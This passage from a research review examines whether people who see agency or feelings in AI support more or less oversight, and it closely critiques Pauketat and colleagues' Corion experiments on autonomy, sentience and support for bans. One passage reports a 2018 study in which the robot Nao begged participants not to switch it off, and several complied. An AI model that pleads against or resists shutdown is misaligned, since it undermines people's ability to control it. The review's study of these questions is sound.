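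YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 US adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April and asked how well AI performs various jobs compared with professionals. The question measures perceived competence, which people distinguish from having one's own goals. For translation, 47% thought AI was better than people and 19% thought it was worse. For running a business, which demands a lot of planning, 12% thought AI was better and 52% thought it was worse, while 14% expected it to be better in a decade.

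The public may not entirely separate competence from experience. In a 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most members of the public said an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 55% rated AI worse than professionals at therapy, 57% at judging court cases and 51% at writing novels. People may think AI is bad at these jobs because they believe it can't feel. If so, those who come to think it does the jobs well might conclude either that it feels or that the jobs never required feeling. AI researchers already lean towards the second view, since no task on Dreksler and colleagues' list struck a majority of them as requiring subjective experience.

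Neither 2026 poll included questions about whether AI has motives of its own, decides its own goals or seeks power. The most recent national figures on those beliefs come from the 2023 AIMS supplement.

### Who sees more of each

Rainie and Husser broke down their results by how much people used AI, how sociable they were and how old they were. The table gives the percentage in each group who agreed:

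| Group | AI can think and reason | AI cares about my well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Low usage | 33% | 12% |
| Moderate usage | 54% | 29% |
| High usage | 76% | 53% |
| High sociability | 58% | 30% |
| Low sociability | 65% | 46% |
| Aged 45 and over | 52% | 19% |
| Aged 18 to 44 | 64% | 45% |

The largest differences are by usage, with heavier users more likely to believe both that AI thinks and that it cares about them. A majority of the heaviest users believed that AI cared about them. The poll can't show which came first, since people who feel that a chatbot cares about them have a reason to use it more. Age and sociability are more strongly related to perceived care than to perceived thought. The gap between younger and older users is 26 points for care and 12 for thought, and the gap between the least and most sociable is 16 and 7 points. These groups overlap, since adults under 50 were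 about twice as likely as older adults to use AI as a companion.

The pattern for sociability fits the findings of *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (Jacobs, 2025), a doctoral thesis reporting eleven experiments from 2020 to 2024. Jacobs found that loneliness predicted attributing more experience, but not more agency, to language models, and that the strength of this link depended on people's prior exposure to the models. Lonely people have a motive to find a companion that can feel, but believing that a chatbot can plan gives them little company. However, low sociability is not the same as loneliness, and Rainie and Husser's sample left out lonely people who don't use AI for company.

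The evidence is mixed on whether people who are more familiar with AI see more mind in it. A 2026 review, *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, reports that people who knew AI systems better attributed more consciousness to language models. Ladak and colleagues cite a study by Jacobs and others in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after reading three of its replies. But Prolific participants saw less mind in AI than the national AIMS sample did, even though they had much more contact with it. 64% of them had held a conversation with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the national sample.

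Prolific participants scored 5 points below the national sample on the index of perceived mind. Pauketat and colleagues tried to explain this gap with a decomposition, a method that estimates how much of the gap between two groups would remain if they had the same characteristics. None of the characteristics they examined, such as age, income and politics, accounted for it. People with more exposure to AI products and stories tended to see more mind in AI, and Prolific participants had more exposure, which by itself would have put them about 1.4 points above the national sample.

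Contact with AI may push people in different directions. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which people judged passages of dialogue from language models. Overall, emotional expression and reflection on its own thinking did more than apparent knowledge to make a model seem conscious. But the same cue raised attributions of consciousness among some respondents and lowered them among others, a difference that an average across the whole sample would hide. For example, when a chatbot writes that it feels sad, one reader may see a sign of an inner life and another may see imitation.

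Almost all of these figures come from Americans. Ladak and colleagues note that attitudes to AI vary between cultures and that their results need testing elsewhere. There are no comparable ratings to show whether people in, say, Japan or Germany see more agency or experience in the same systems, so the American levels can't be assumed to hold worldwide.

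## Why might either perception make people want more control?

Seeing agency or experience in an AI can change someone's support for oversight only through a mediator, which is psychologists' term for an intermediate step, such as how dangerous the AI seems or how far they trust it. Perceived agency could raise support by making people afraid, or lower it by making the AI seem competent. Perceived experience could raise support by making people uneasy, or lower it by making them sympathetic. Experiments have mostly tested whether a perception changes the mediator, and far fewer have tested whether the mediator then changes an opinion about policy.

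### Fear of machines that act on their own

People may fear a machine with plans of its own because those plans could conflict with theirs. In an early test of this idea, *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. Viewers of the supposedly autonomous robots found robots in general more threatening, had more negative attitudes towards them and were more opposed to robotics research. Distrust of robots in general gives people a reason to want rules, because they cannot resolve it by avoiding a single machine.

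The researchers measured "realistic" threats to people's jobs, resources and safety, and identity threats to the sense that people differ from machines in some important way. Both helped explain why the autonomous robots turned viewers against robots and robotics research, and realistic threats often explained more. *Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019) similarly linked aversion to autonomous technology to concerns about control of the situation and about human uniqueness.

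The two threats could lead people to want different kinds of oversight. Safety testing might satisfy someone who fears injury, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who dislikes the idea of a machine with a will, since a machine can pass every test and still have one. Stopping the research would address both worries, so opposition to research isn't evidence of which one matters more. The category of realistic threats includes both unemployment and injury, so viewers who fear either one score high on it, though the two groups may want different laws.

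Some fears about robots don't depend on agency, because a criminal could use a robot that has no goals of its own. Ferrari and colleagues (2016) describe an earlier study that collected comments from 900 Japanese people who had watched videos of humanoid robots. Many comments expressed a fear for human identity and relationships, and many expressed a fear that someone would use the robots for evil.

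The 2017 experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about agency. Its description of autonomy included the ability to ignore orders, so viewers may have objected to disobedience more than to independence. The description of Gray and Wegner's planning computer, the Delta-Cray, did not mention disobedience, and that computer caused little unease. (Unease and threat are different measures, which may account for some of the contrast.)

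The other weakness is that Złotowski and colleagues varied what viewers believed about the robots but could only measure how threatened they felt. Someone who turned against robots for another reason might then have described them as threatening. Opposing robotics research also doesn't necessarily mean supporting a particular control on AI. The experiments with the Corion story measured perceived harm and support for bans separately, so they are a closer test of whether perceived harm leads people to support a particular control.

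In other settings, apparent agency has made people more cooperative. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of research on how people treat AI, describes a laboratory study in which 48 people watched a film with a robot in the room. The robot brought them food, remarked that the room needed cleaning, offered to do it and asked for help. Most people helped, and those who thought the robot was acting of its own accord did so 50% more quickly. People's reactions probably depend on what the machine appears to want, and a robot that appears to want to tidy a room gives them little reason for alarm.

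People can also feel threatened by a machine and still want it around. Grundke's doctoral thesis, *Head and Heart* (2023), reports two experiments in which people worked with a machine that outperformed them at job-relevant tasks. In one, 104 people met a small robot called NAO, and in the other, 589 people used a simulated AI. Participants felt that the machine threatened their status, as Grundke had predicted. Contrary to her prediction, those who felt more threatened were more willing to interact with it. The strongest predictor of willingness was how useful the machine seemed, and usefulness also explained why it was threatening. People who are willing to use a machine may still want it regulated.

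### Unease at machines that seem to feel

Research on unease about robots began with how robots look. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they look more human, until they look almost human and become eerie. He called this sharp drop in liking the uncanny valley. Gray and Wegner suggested in 2012 that a robot's human-like face is unsettling because it makes people think the robot can feel.

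In one experiment, people watched a film of the robot Kaspar that showed either its human-like face or only the wiring at its back. Seeing the face made people more uneasy (1.77 against 1.32 on a five-point scale) and led them to credit Kaspar with more experience, but not more agency.

In another experiment, Gray and Wegner showed 44 people a picture of a man and described him as normal, as unable to plan or set goals, or as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear. The man without feelings scored 2.88 for unease, while the man who could not plan scored 1.98, about the same as the normal man's 1.88. They concluded that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and become uneasy when either expectation fails.

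Gray and Wegner thought the planning computer had bothered nobody partly because people were already familiar with machines that had considerable agency. If they are right, unease could fade as people get used to chatbots that talk about their feelings. Their samples were small and young, with an average age of 19 in the Delta-Cray experiment.

Larger studies have since supported much of the original result. In *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments using descriptions of a new generation of robots. Participants found a robot that could feel eerier than one that could plan and control itself. They found the planning robot eerier than one presented as a tool, so agency caused some unease, unlike in 2012. The differences were smaller when the text placed the robot in a nursing home or similar setting, perhaps because people think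 carers should have feelings.

Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024), in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, repeated the comparison with 391 German speakers and then with 617 Americans. One text described a robot called Ellix that could think and feel, and the other described Ellix as a tool that only followed instructions. These are the average ratings of eeriness on a scale from 1 to 7:

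| Sample | Ellix with a mind | Ellix as a tool | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| German speakers | 3.38 | 1.91 | 0.98 |
| Americans | 3.78 | 2.40 | 0.74 |

These are large effects by the standards of psychology, although even the Ellix with a mind scored just below the middle of the scale. The experiments can't show whether thinking or feeling was responsible, because the same text gave Ellix both. Among German speakers with very negative attitudes towards robots, giving Ellix a mind raised eeriness by 1.96 points, compared with 1.07 points among those with fairly positive attitudes. Enthusiasm for technology roughly halved this increase. Descriptions of feeling machines may therefore most unsettle people who already disliked robots, and who may already favour controls.

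Nearly all this evidence comes from written descriptions, and the effect often shrinks when people can see the machine. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) reports that a 2024 meta-analysis by MacDorman found that appearance often affected eeriness more than described feelings did. The effect of described feelings became negligible when a picture or a robot accompanied the description. Ratajczyk's doctoral thesis on the uncanny valley describes a virtual-reality study in which appearance also mattered more than the kind of mind the character had.

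In two of Grundke's experiments, with 559 and 396 participants, people watched videos of a human harming a robot. The robot's described mental abilities did not make people averse to it, but its apparent incompetence did, even though the human had caused that incompetence.

This objection applies less to chatbots because they have no body, and MacDorman accepted that perceived minds remain important for such AI. In 2012, Gray and Wegner guessed that a sophisticated chatbot that conveyed emotions might be unnerving. Jang and colleagues came close to testing this by having 193 Korean university students talk to an AI counsellor that followed a script. One version gave only general information, another described how students it had counselled felt overwhelmed and frustrated, and a third claimed to have felt that way itself. The counsellor's picture was either machine-like or a photograph of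 a woman.

With the machine-like picture, students felt closer to the counsellor that talked about other students' feelings (4.21 out of 7) than to the one that talked about its own (3.45). With the photograph, they felt closer to the one that talked about its own (4.11 against 3.35). Trust followed the same pattern. A machine that claims feelings can evidently put people off, but Jang and colleagues did not measure eeriness, and disbelief would explain the result equally well. Students rated the machine-like counsellor as less human-like when it claimed its own feelings than when it reported other students' feelings.

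None of these studies connected unease to opinions about policy. Grundke concluded that people seem willing to put up with their aversion if they can see that the machine is useful and it is not fully autonomous.

### Sympathy

Perceiving experience in AI may also make people want less control over it, because people usually want to protect whatever can suffer. Among the 14 AI systems that Ladak and colleagues studied, perceived experience was more than twice as strongly related to moral consideration as perceived agency. The link with experience was also stronger for the AIs than for the animals, people and objects in the study. Ladak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were less willing to sacrifice a robot in a moral dilemma, and more willing to grant it rights, if it could feel.

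This might affect how readily people use an off switch. In a 2018 experiment described in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*, people worked on tasks with a robot called Nao and were then asked to turn it off. In 43 cases, the robot said it was afraid of the dark and begged them not to. Thirteen people left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to turn it off as people whose robot had said nothing.

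Nao's plea suggested that the robot was afraid and had a will of its own, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of perceived experience. Hesitating to switch off a robot also doesn't mean opposing an off switch. A person who felt sorry for Nao might still want somebody to be able to shut down a dangerous system. Someone who knew they would hesitate might even prefer a mechanism that didn't depend on them.

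Most people have little sympathy for AI. In studies that Ladak and colleagues review, people showed less moral concern for AI and robots than for apple trees and murderers. When researchers asked about 11 possible rights for AI, most people weakly supported protection against cruelty and did not support the other ten. Sympathy could reduce support for oversight among the minority who firmly believe that AI feels, but it probably has little effect on average support. It could also increase support for bans on creating AI that can suffer.

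### Trust

People who trust an AI may see less need to control it. Before chatbots became common, researchers found that people trusted self-driving cars more if the cars had human-like features such as a name, a gender and a voice, even though these features did not affect how well the cars drove. A voice might make a car seem intelligent, capable of feeling, or both, so the result doesn't show which perception increased trust.

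For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 American adults in the summer of 2024 to rate how capable ChatGPT was of ten mental states related to intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear, pleasure and guilt. The average ratings were 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

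The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice and could change their answer. The researchers said the advice came from ChatGPT, but they had taken it from people who had done the task earlier, which let them control its accuracy. The advice was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants. When it contradicted them, they switched 58% of the time.

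People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT followed its advice considerably more often, while those who attributed more experience to it did so slightly less often. The second result was barely statistically significant. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts. They add that the pattern could differ for advice about relationships or mental health, where people might value an adviser that can feel.

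Participants who rated ChatGPT as more likely to be conscious tended to say they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they took its advice slightly less often during the task (−0.10). Support for oversight is also self-reported, so stated trust may predict it better than advice-taking does. If so, people who see consciousness in AI might want *less* control over it, even though they are no more likely to do what it suggests.

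This study was correlational, so differences between users could explain part of the result. People who often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice, and whatever draws people to those apps might account for both.

The finding about intelligence also covers only part of agency, because the ten items included planning, choosing and deciding but not whether ChatGPT had goals or motives of its own. In the earlier AIMS results, people distinguished that kind of self-direction from competence, and seeing it in an AI may well reduce trust.

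Trusting an answer is also very different from trusting a system to operate without supervision. Someone can trust ChatGPT's answer about the population of Colombia and still want the government to test the next model before its release. Opinion surveys that cover both trust and regulation are a better way to check whether the two are related.

### Blame

If people see an AI as an agent, they may blame it for harm they would otherwise have blamed on its maker. A company whose chatbot gave dangerous advice would benefit if the public blamed the chatbot, and voters who did so might see less need for rules on companies. Ladak and colleagues gave this possibility as a reason to compare AIs with corporations. They argued that responsibility could shift away from developers if people saw a chatbot or a self-driving car as about as morally responsible as a corporation.

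Ladak and colleagues review several earlier experiments that support the first step, from perceived agency to blame. People held crime-prediction systems more responsible when the systems were more autonomous, and were more willing to punish robots that looked more human because those robots seemed better able to think. But people also held robots more responsible for their choices in moral dilemmas when they perceived more experience in them, so the effect isn't limited to agency. In Ladak and colleagues' own data, perceived agency was less closely tied to responsibility for AIs than for other entities.

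Other results suggest that people still blame organisations more than AIs. In an experiment by Stuart and Kneer, a human, a corporation or a robot chose a fertiliser that polluted groundwater. People blamed the robot to some degree, but less than the human or the corporation. In Ladak and colleagues' survey, people rated a corporation far higher on moral responsibility than any of the 14 AIs.

That comparison is reassuring but indirect. The survey described a generic corporation unconnected to any of the AIs, and participants rated each entity separately. It therefore doesn't show whether blaming a self-driving car makes people blame its manufacturer less. People can hold both fully responsible.

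Seeing an AI as an agent might even lead people to hold its maker more responsible. In many places, a dog's owner must pay if it bites someone, although the dog decided to bite. People could similarly reason that a company should answer for releasing a machine that makes its own decisions. To test this properly, researchers would need to vary how autonomous an AI seems in a story about harm, then ask people how much its maker is to blame and what rules the maker should face.

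### The direction of each route

The table sets out what each route predicts if every step in it holds.

| Perception | What it may change | Predicted effect on support for oversight | Least certain step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Fear for jobs and safety | More support | Whether fear leads people to want a particular control |
| Agency | Fear for human uniqueness | More support, especially for bans | Whether people want laws to protect their uniqueness |
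| Agency, as competence | Trust in the AI's answers | Less support | Whether trust in answers extends to trust without supervision |
| Agency | Blame on the machine | Less support for rules on companies | Whether blaming the machine reduces blame on its maker |
| Experience | Unease | More support | Whether uneasy people want rules or just avoid the machine |
| Experience | Moral consideration | Less support for shutting AI down, more for bans on creating AI that can suffer | Whether enough people believe that AI feels |
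| Experience | Trust | More support if trust falls, less if it rises | Whether stated trust or behaviour is the better guide |

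## What happens when an AI is described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither?

In April 2026, Pauketat and colleagues published four experiments that tested whether perceiving AI as autonomous or sentient changes support for bans. They varied their description of Corion, an imaginary assistant, and measured what 2,702 Americans thought about AI afterwards. Describing Corion as autonomous made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that included that description, but did not change support for bans in any of them. Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in the next and made no difference in the largest.

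### How the experiments worked

The researchers first ran three pilot studies, with 374 participants in all, to find out what people understand by "autonomy" and "sentience". In one, 124 people wrote their own definitions, describing autonomy in terms of independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience in terms of feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. Another 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each word, and 150 tried out draft descriptions.

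Participants in the main experiments read that Corion was a "smart artificial assistant" that did calculations, solved problems, and found and summarised information. They then read seven statements about its capacities and an example of how it had responded to a cool breeze:

| Version | One of the seven statements | When the breeze cools the room |
|---|---|---|
| Not autonomous | "cannot turn themselves on ever" | Corion stays off until someone needs a calculation |
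| Autonomous | "can turn themselves on at any time" | Corion turns itself on and reads about wind and heat instead of doing maths |
| Not sentient | "does not have moods or emotions" | Corion feels nothing |
| Sentient | "has unlimited sensing capacities" | Corion feels intense pleasure, then stays content for a long time |

The versions of Corion are extremes. Today's AI agents fall between the two descriptions of autonomy, and no machine has unlimited senses. Real systems differ from one another less than these versions do, so learning about real systems would probably change opinions less than reading about Corion did.

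Every version ended with the same account of a working day. The morning went well, but in the afternoon Corion got the blame for a mistake and had to work overtime while its colleagues stopped. Since all the groups read this account, it can't by itself explain the differences between them. But unfair treatment is worse for someone who can feel it, so the story may have encouraged readers of the sentient version to pity Corion more than fear it.

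Participants rated Corion's mind, autonomy and sentience from 0 to 100. The other questions were about robots and AIs in general, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three were about harm, three were about global bans, and nine measured moral consideration. Of those nine, six were about how people should treat AI, such as whether it deserves respect, and three were about whether considerations such as fairness apply to it. Pauketat and colleagues took the questions on harm, fairness and bans from *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022), an earlier survey of 300 Americans.

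The researchers preregistered all four experiments, recording their predictions and methods publicly in advance. They predicted that autonomy and sentience would each make people see more mind in Corion, give AI more moral consideration and find it more threatening. They also expected support for regulation to rise.

### Effects on perceived harm and bans

Experiment 1 varied only autonomy, and Experiment 2 varied only sentience. In Experiments 3 and 4, each participant read that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The table shows how much each description changed people's answers, measured as Cohen's d. The values for Experiments 1 and 2 are as published, and those for Experiments 3 and 4 are converted from the published F statistics. "No reliable effect" means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than 5% of the time.

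| Experiment | Description | Participants | Perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | 254 | 0.28 | No reliable effect |
| 2 | Sentient | 256 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Autonomous | 741 | 0.24 | No reliable effect |
| 3 | Sentient | 741 | No reliable effect | −0.15 |
| 4 | Autonomous | 1,451 | 0.11 | No reliable effect |
| 4 | Sentient | 1,451 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

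In Experiment 1, readers of the autonomous version rated AI about half a point more harmful on the seven-point scale. The effect was smaller in each later experiment. People may have become used to the idea of machines that act by themselves, but the three estimates are close enough that the decline could also be due to chance.

Pauketat and colleagues report that all three experiments confirmed their prediction that autonomy would make AI more threatening. They tested this with measures of perceived harm and support for bans, and only perceived harm changed. Readers who see only their summary of which predictions succeeded could miss that autonomy had no effect on policy views.

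The results for sentience are harder to interpret. In Experiment 2, people who read that Corion could feel supported bans about 0.6 points more than people who read that it couldn't, and thought AI was more harmful. In Experiment 3, the same description slightly reduced support for bans and did not change how harmful people thought AI was. In Experiment 4, it affected neither.

Describing an AI as sentient as well as autonomous did not reliably make people see more harm in AI. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kitchens and Meier, in which people found an AI that could both think and feel scarier than one that could do only one of these. In Experiment 3, people who read that Corion was both autonomous and sentient saw more harm in AI than people who read that it was neither or only sentient, but not reliably more than people who read that it was only autonomous. In Experiment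 4, which had about twice as many participants, no two groups differed reliably in how much harm they saw or how much they supported bans.

### Moral consideration, and how each perception affected the other

The autonomous and sentient descriptions both increased moral consideration more consistently than they increased fear. The table also shows two unintended effects, how much the autonomous description changed perceived sentience and how much the sentient description changed perceived autonomy.

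| Experiment | Description | How people should treat AI | Whether fairness applies to AI | The other perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | 0.44 | 0.33 | 1.30 |
| 2 | Sentient | 0.24 (p = .054) | 0.26 | 1.64 |
| 3 | Autonomous | 0.22 | 0.14 (p = .060) | 0.26 |
| 3 | Sentient | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4 | Autonomous | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 4 | Sentient | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The two results with p-values narrowly missed the 5% threshold, but all twelve effects on moral consideration were in the same direction. Describing an AI as either autonomous or sentient seemed to be enough to increase moral consideration. In Experiment 4, people who read that Corion was neither gave AI less moral consideration than every other group. Those who read that it was both did not give reliably more than those who read that it was only one.

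Describing an AI as autonomous therefore made people both more afraid of AI and more concerned about how others treat it. If that concern makes people reluctant to support bans, it could cancel out the effect of the fear. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), which reports the 2021 wave of an earlier survey, gives little support to this explanation. It found no correlation between support for the same three bans and moral consideration for sentient AI.

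The last column of the table shows how readily people infer capacities they haven't read about. In Experiment 1, participants weren't told whether Corion could feel, but those who read that it was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher out of 100. In Experiment 2, those who read that it was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. In Experiments 3 and 4, every participant read about both capacities, and these effects shrank to between a fifth and about a quarter of their earlier size. People still rated a Corion that could never turn itself on as more autonomous if it was described as having feelings.

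Describing an AI as sentient changed its perceived autonomy more than describing it as autonomous changed its perceived sentience. This fits the pilot studies, where people counted free will as part of sentience. People who read that an AI is sentient may infer that it also has a will.

### Why did the effect of sentience on bans change?

Pauketat and colleagues considered two explanations for the reversal between Experiments 2 and 3. One is that people were reading very different news stories about AI by the time of Experiment 3, which was run after the release of ChatGPT. It isn't obvious, though, why those stories would make people less supportive of bans when an AI is described as sentient, and the negative effect did not recur in Experiment 4, also run after the release.

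The other explanation is that Experiment 3 separated two ideas that people usually combine. It labeled autonomy and sentience separately, and a sentient machine without autonomy may have confused readers who think of sentience as including autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues removed the labels in Experiment 4 to test this. The negative effect disappeared, but the positive effect from Experiment 2 did not return. The labels can't explain the whole change, since the descriptions in Experiment 2 had them too. Every reader in Experiment 4 also still read about both capacities, so the experiment did not test whether separating them was responsible.

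Separating autonomy from sentience helps explain the results for perceived harm. In Experiment 2, readers assumed that a Corion with feelings was also fairly autonomous, and they may have feared the autonomy. When later experiments specified whether Corion was autonomous, its feelings no longer made AI seem more harmful. Exploratory analyses of Experiment 4 also supported the idea that sentience makes AI seem more threatening by making it seem autonomous.

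But assumed autonomy is a poor explanation for the 0.6-point rise in support for bans in Experiment 2. If it were the cause, Experiment 1 should have produced a larger rise, because its description raised perceived autonomy by 63 points, compared with 37 in Experiment 2. Yet Experiment 1 found no reliable effect on support for bans. Either sentience itself made people more willing to support bans in Experiment 2, or the result was partly due to chance.

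Each result on its own could well be due to chance. The p-values for the effects on bans were .016 in Experiment 2 and .037 in Experiment 3, and each experiment had seven outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would look reliable by chance. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the whole pattern. A rough calculation from the published statistics, which does not appear in the paper, finds that three results this far apart would occur less than 1% of the time if the true effect were the same in every experiment. That figure overstates the evidence, because this outcome was chosen for the calculation after its odd pattern had been noticed.

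The average effect across the three experiments, weighted by their size, is within 0.02 of zero. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is 0.04. The experiments therefore provide no good evidence that describing an AI as sentient changes support for these bans on average, though it may do so under conditions nobody has yet identified.

### Larger effects "on average"

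Pauketat and colleagues also pooled their results in a meta-analysis and concluded that sentience "was more impactful than autonomy". The average d was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. The average combines 42 effects, from seven outcomes in each of six comparisons. Only six of the 42 are about bans, so the result does not show that describing an AI as sentient influences policy views more than describing it as autonomous.

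Experiment 2 shows how little the policy result matters to the average. These were the effects of describing Corion as sentient:

| Outcome | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Corion's sentience | 2.91 |
| Corion's mind | 2.14 |
| Corion's autonomy | 1.64 |
| Perceived harm | 0.32 |
| Support for bans | 0.30 |
| Whether fairness applies to AI | 0.26 |
| How people should treat AI | 0.24 |

The simple average is 1.12, and the three ratings of Corion itself account for 86% of the total. If the effect on bans had been zero, the average would still have been 1.07.

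Pauketat and colleagues repeated the meta-analysis without the ratings of autonomy and sentience and got consistent results. But they kept the rating of Corion's mind, which was based partly on whether Corion has feelings, so people who had just read that Corion had intense moods gave it a high score. In Experiments 3 and 4, the sentient description raised this rating by about 2.5 and 2.0 standard deviations, while the autonomous description raised it by 0.8 and 0.7.

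The order is different for the outcomes closest to oversight. In the two experiments that tested both descriptions, describing AI as autonomous made it seem more harmful, but describing it as sentient did not. Neither description had an average effect on support for bans that can be distinguished from zero.

### Could the experiments have missed a small effect?

Describing an AI as autonomous increased perceived harm but not support for bans, even though people who saw more harm in AI were consistently more supportive of bans (correlations of 0.51, 0.49, 0.45 and 0.58 in the four experiments). The increase in perceived harm was so small that any resulting change in policy views would have been hard to detect.

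The following calculation is not in the paper. In Experiment 4, the autonomous description raised perceived harm by about 0.11 standard deviations. Suppose that harm is the only route from autonomy to policy views, and that each additional standard deviation of perceived harm raises support for bans by 0.58 standard deviations, as the correlation would imply if it were entirely causal. The expected effect on support for bans is then:

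0.11 × 0.58 ≈ 0.06

There were 726 people in the groups that read about an autonomous Corion and 725 in the others. The standard error of the difference between them, in standard deviations, is:

√(1/726 + 1/725) ≈ 0.05

The expected effect is barely larger than the typical chance error, so an experiment of this size would detect it about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would have required about 8,700 people, six times as many as took part.

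The observed effect was almost exactly zero, but the data are compatible with anything between about −0.1 and 0.1, including 0.06. Experiment 4 therefore can't rule out that autonomy slightly increases support for bans by making AI seem more harmful. A large effect is unlikely, because an experiment with 1,451 people would almost certainly have detected an increase of 0.3 standard deviations, the effect that sentience had in Experiment 2.

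The expected effect could also be smaller than 0.06. If some of the 0.58 correlation comes from a general dislike of AI, making AI seem more harmful would change support for bans by less than calculated.

Combining all three experiments on autonomy gives a slightly stronger test. The same method predicts an average effect of about 0.08, but the observed average was at most 0.03 (standard error 0.04). Perceived harm may influence support for bans less than the correlations suggest, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Pauketat and colleagues' exploratory analyses of Experiment 4 found preliminary evidence that the description increased perceived harm by making Corion seem more autonomous, but no similar evidence for policy support.

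### What the questions about bans measured

Pauketat and colleagues call their policy outcome "AI Caution". It is the average of three questions about whether people support a global ban on developing:

- sentience in robots or AIs
- AI-enhanced humans
- robot-human hybrids

Two of the scale's three items are about altering humans, and none mentions autonomous AI, safety testing or an off switch. The scale could therefore miss a change in policy views caused by a story about an autonomous assistant.

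This objection has a partial answer. Participants responded very consistently to the three questions (reliability was at least .90 in every experiment), so they may have treated them as one question about whether advanced AI has gone too far. If so, a frightening description of almost any AI might have affected their responses to all three. The questions could then measure a general wish to stop AI, but they would still poorly measure support for checking or controlling it.

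The ban on sentient AI has a different problem, because people can support it for opposite reasons. Some may think machines that feel would be dangerous, while others may worry that the machines might suffer. Pauketat and colleagues originally grouped the three bans with policies that might benefit sentient AIs, and they drew some inspiration from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had called for a moratorium on creating artificial experience.

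In the 2021 survey, people who found AI more threatening supported the bans more, but support was unrelated to moral consideration for sentient AI. Fear therefore seems to have been a more common motive than pity. However, pity could have led some people to support the bans and others to oppose them, and these effects would cancel out in the correlation.

Describing Corion as sentient bears directly on only one of the three bans, the ban on sentient AI. Pauketat and colleagues repeated their analysis without the question about that ban and report consistent results, so that question probably doesn't explain the odd findings for sentience.

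Many people may not have settled views about any of these technologies. In 2021, an average of 15% of the national sample chose "No opinion" on the questions about bans, compared with 11% on the questions about harm. Unsettled views might be easy to change, but answers to unfamiliar questions can also be noisy, which makes small changes harder to detect.

### From one AI to all AI

Participants read about one assistant and then gave their opinions of robots and AIs in general. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that beliefs about a single AI's capacities may have little effect on policy preferences. They contrast this with evidence that people generalise from an AI's actions. Manoli and colleagues found that people judged all AIs for the actions of one, and Longoni and colleagues found that people overgeneralised from failures of AI in government.

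Corion does nothing harmful in any version of the story. At worst, the autonomous Corion reads about wind and heat when it should be doing calculations. A story in which an autonomous AI injured someone or deleted a company's records might have more effect on support for bans. Researchers would also need a comparison story in which a machine without autonomy caused the same harm, to tell whether readers were reacting to the autonomy or the harm.

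Support for bans can't have stayed the same only because people read about one AI and were then asked about AI in general. The questions about harm and moral consideration were also about AI in general, and the answers to those did change. People seem to become slightly more worried about AI after reading about Corion without concluding that the world should ban anything.

A global ban is also a drastic response to a single assistant. Some readers may have wanted stricter rules for Corion or assistants like it but seen no reason to stop research everywhere. Pauketat and colleagues do not report what people wanted done about Corion itself.

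### The participants

All the participants who read about Corion came from Prolific. Their average political position in the four experiments was between 2.31 and 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, where lower scores are more liberal. The 2024 AIMS survey found averages of 3.14 in a national sample and 2.83 in a Prolific sample chosen to be more representative. The participants in the experiments were therefore more liberal on average than either AIMS sample.

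The 2024 comparison also found differences in religion and in what people thought about AI:

| Measure | National sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the three bans (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 4.51 |
| Perceived harm (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 4.47 |
| Support for a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Not religious | 22% | 36% |

The two samples differed reliably on 82% of the survey's questions. The Prolific participants were better educated and had lower incomes, but differences like these explained only about 8% of the gap in support for bans. So researchers couldn't reproduce the national figures just by giving more weight to the kinds of people who are scarce on Prolific.

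These differences don't bias the comparisons within each experiment, because random assignment spread the same kinds of people across the groups. But they make it uncertain whether the descriptions would affect the wider public in the same way. Americans outside Prolific have less contact with AI on average, so a description of an autonomous assistant might surprise them more. They are also more worried about AI, and some may already support bans so strongly that a description could not increase their support.

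Pauketat and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check. For Experiment 4, their paper lists 114 such people in the group that read that Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient. This is almost certainly a misprint for 14, because the published totals add up only with 14. The other groups each lost 9 to 22 people this way. If one group had really lost 114, the groups could have differed despite random assignment.

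The share of participants who worked with AI also rose, from 12% in Experiment 1 to 24% in Experiment 4. Now that AI agents are on sale, an assistant that acts by itself may seem less strange than it did to the first participants who read about Corion.

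## In opinion surveys, which perception goes with support for regulation?

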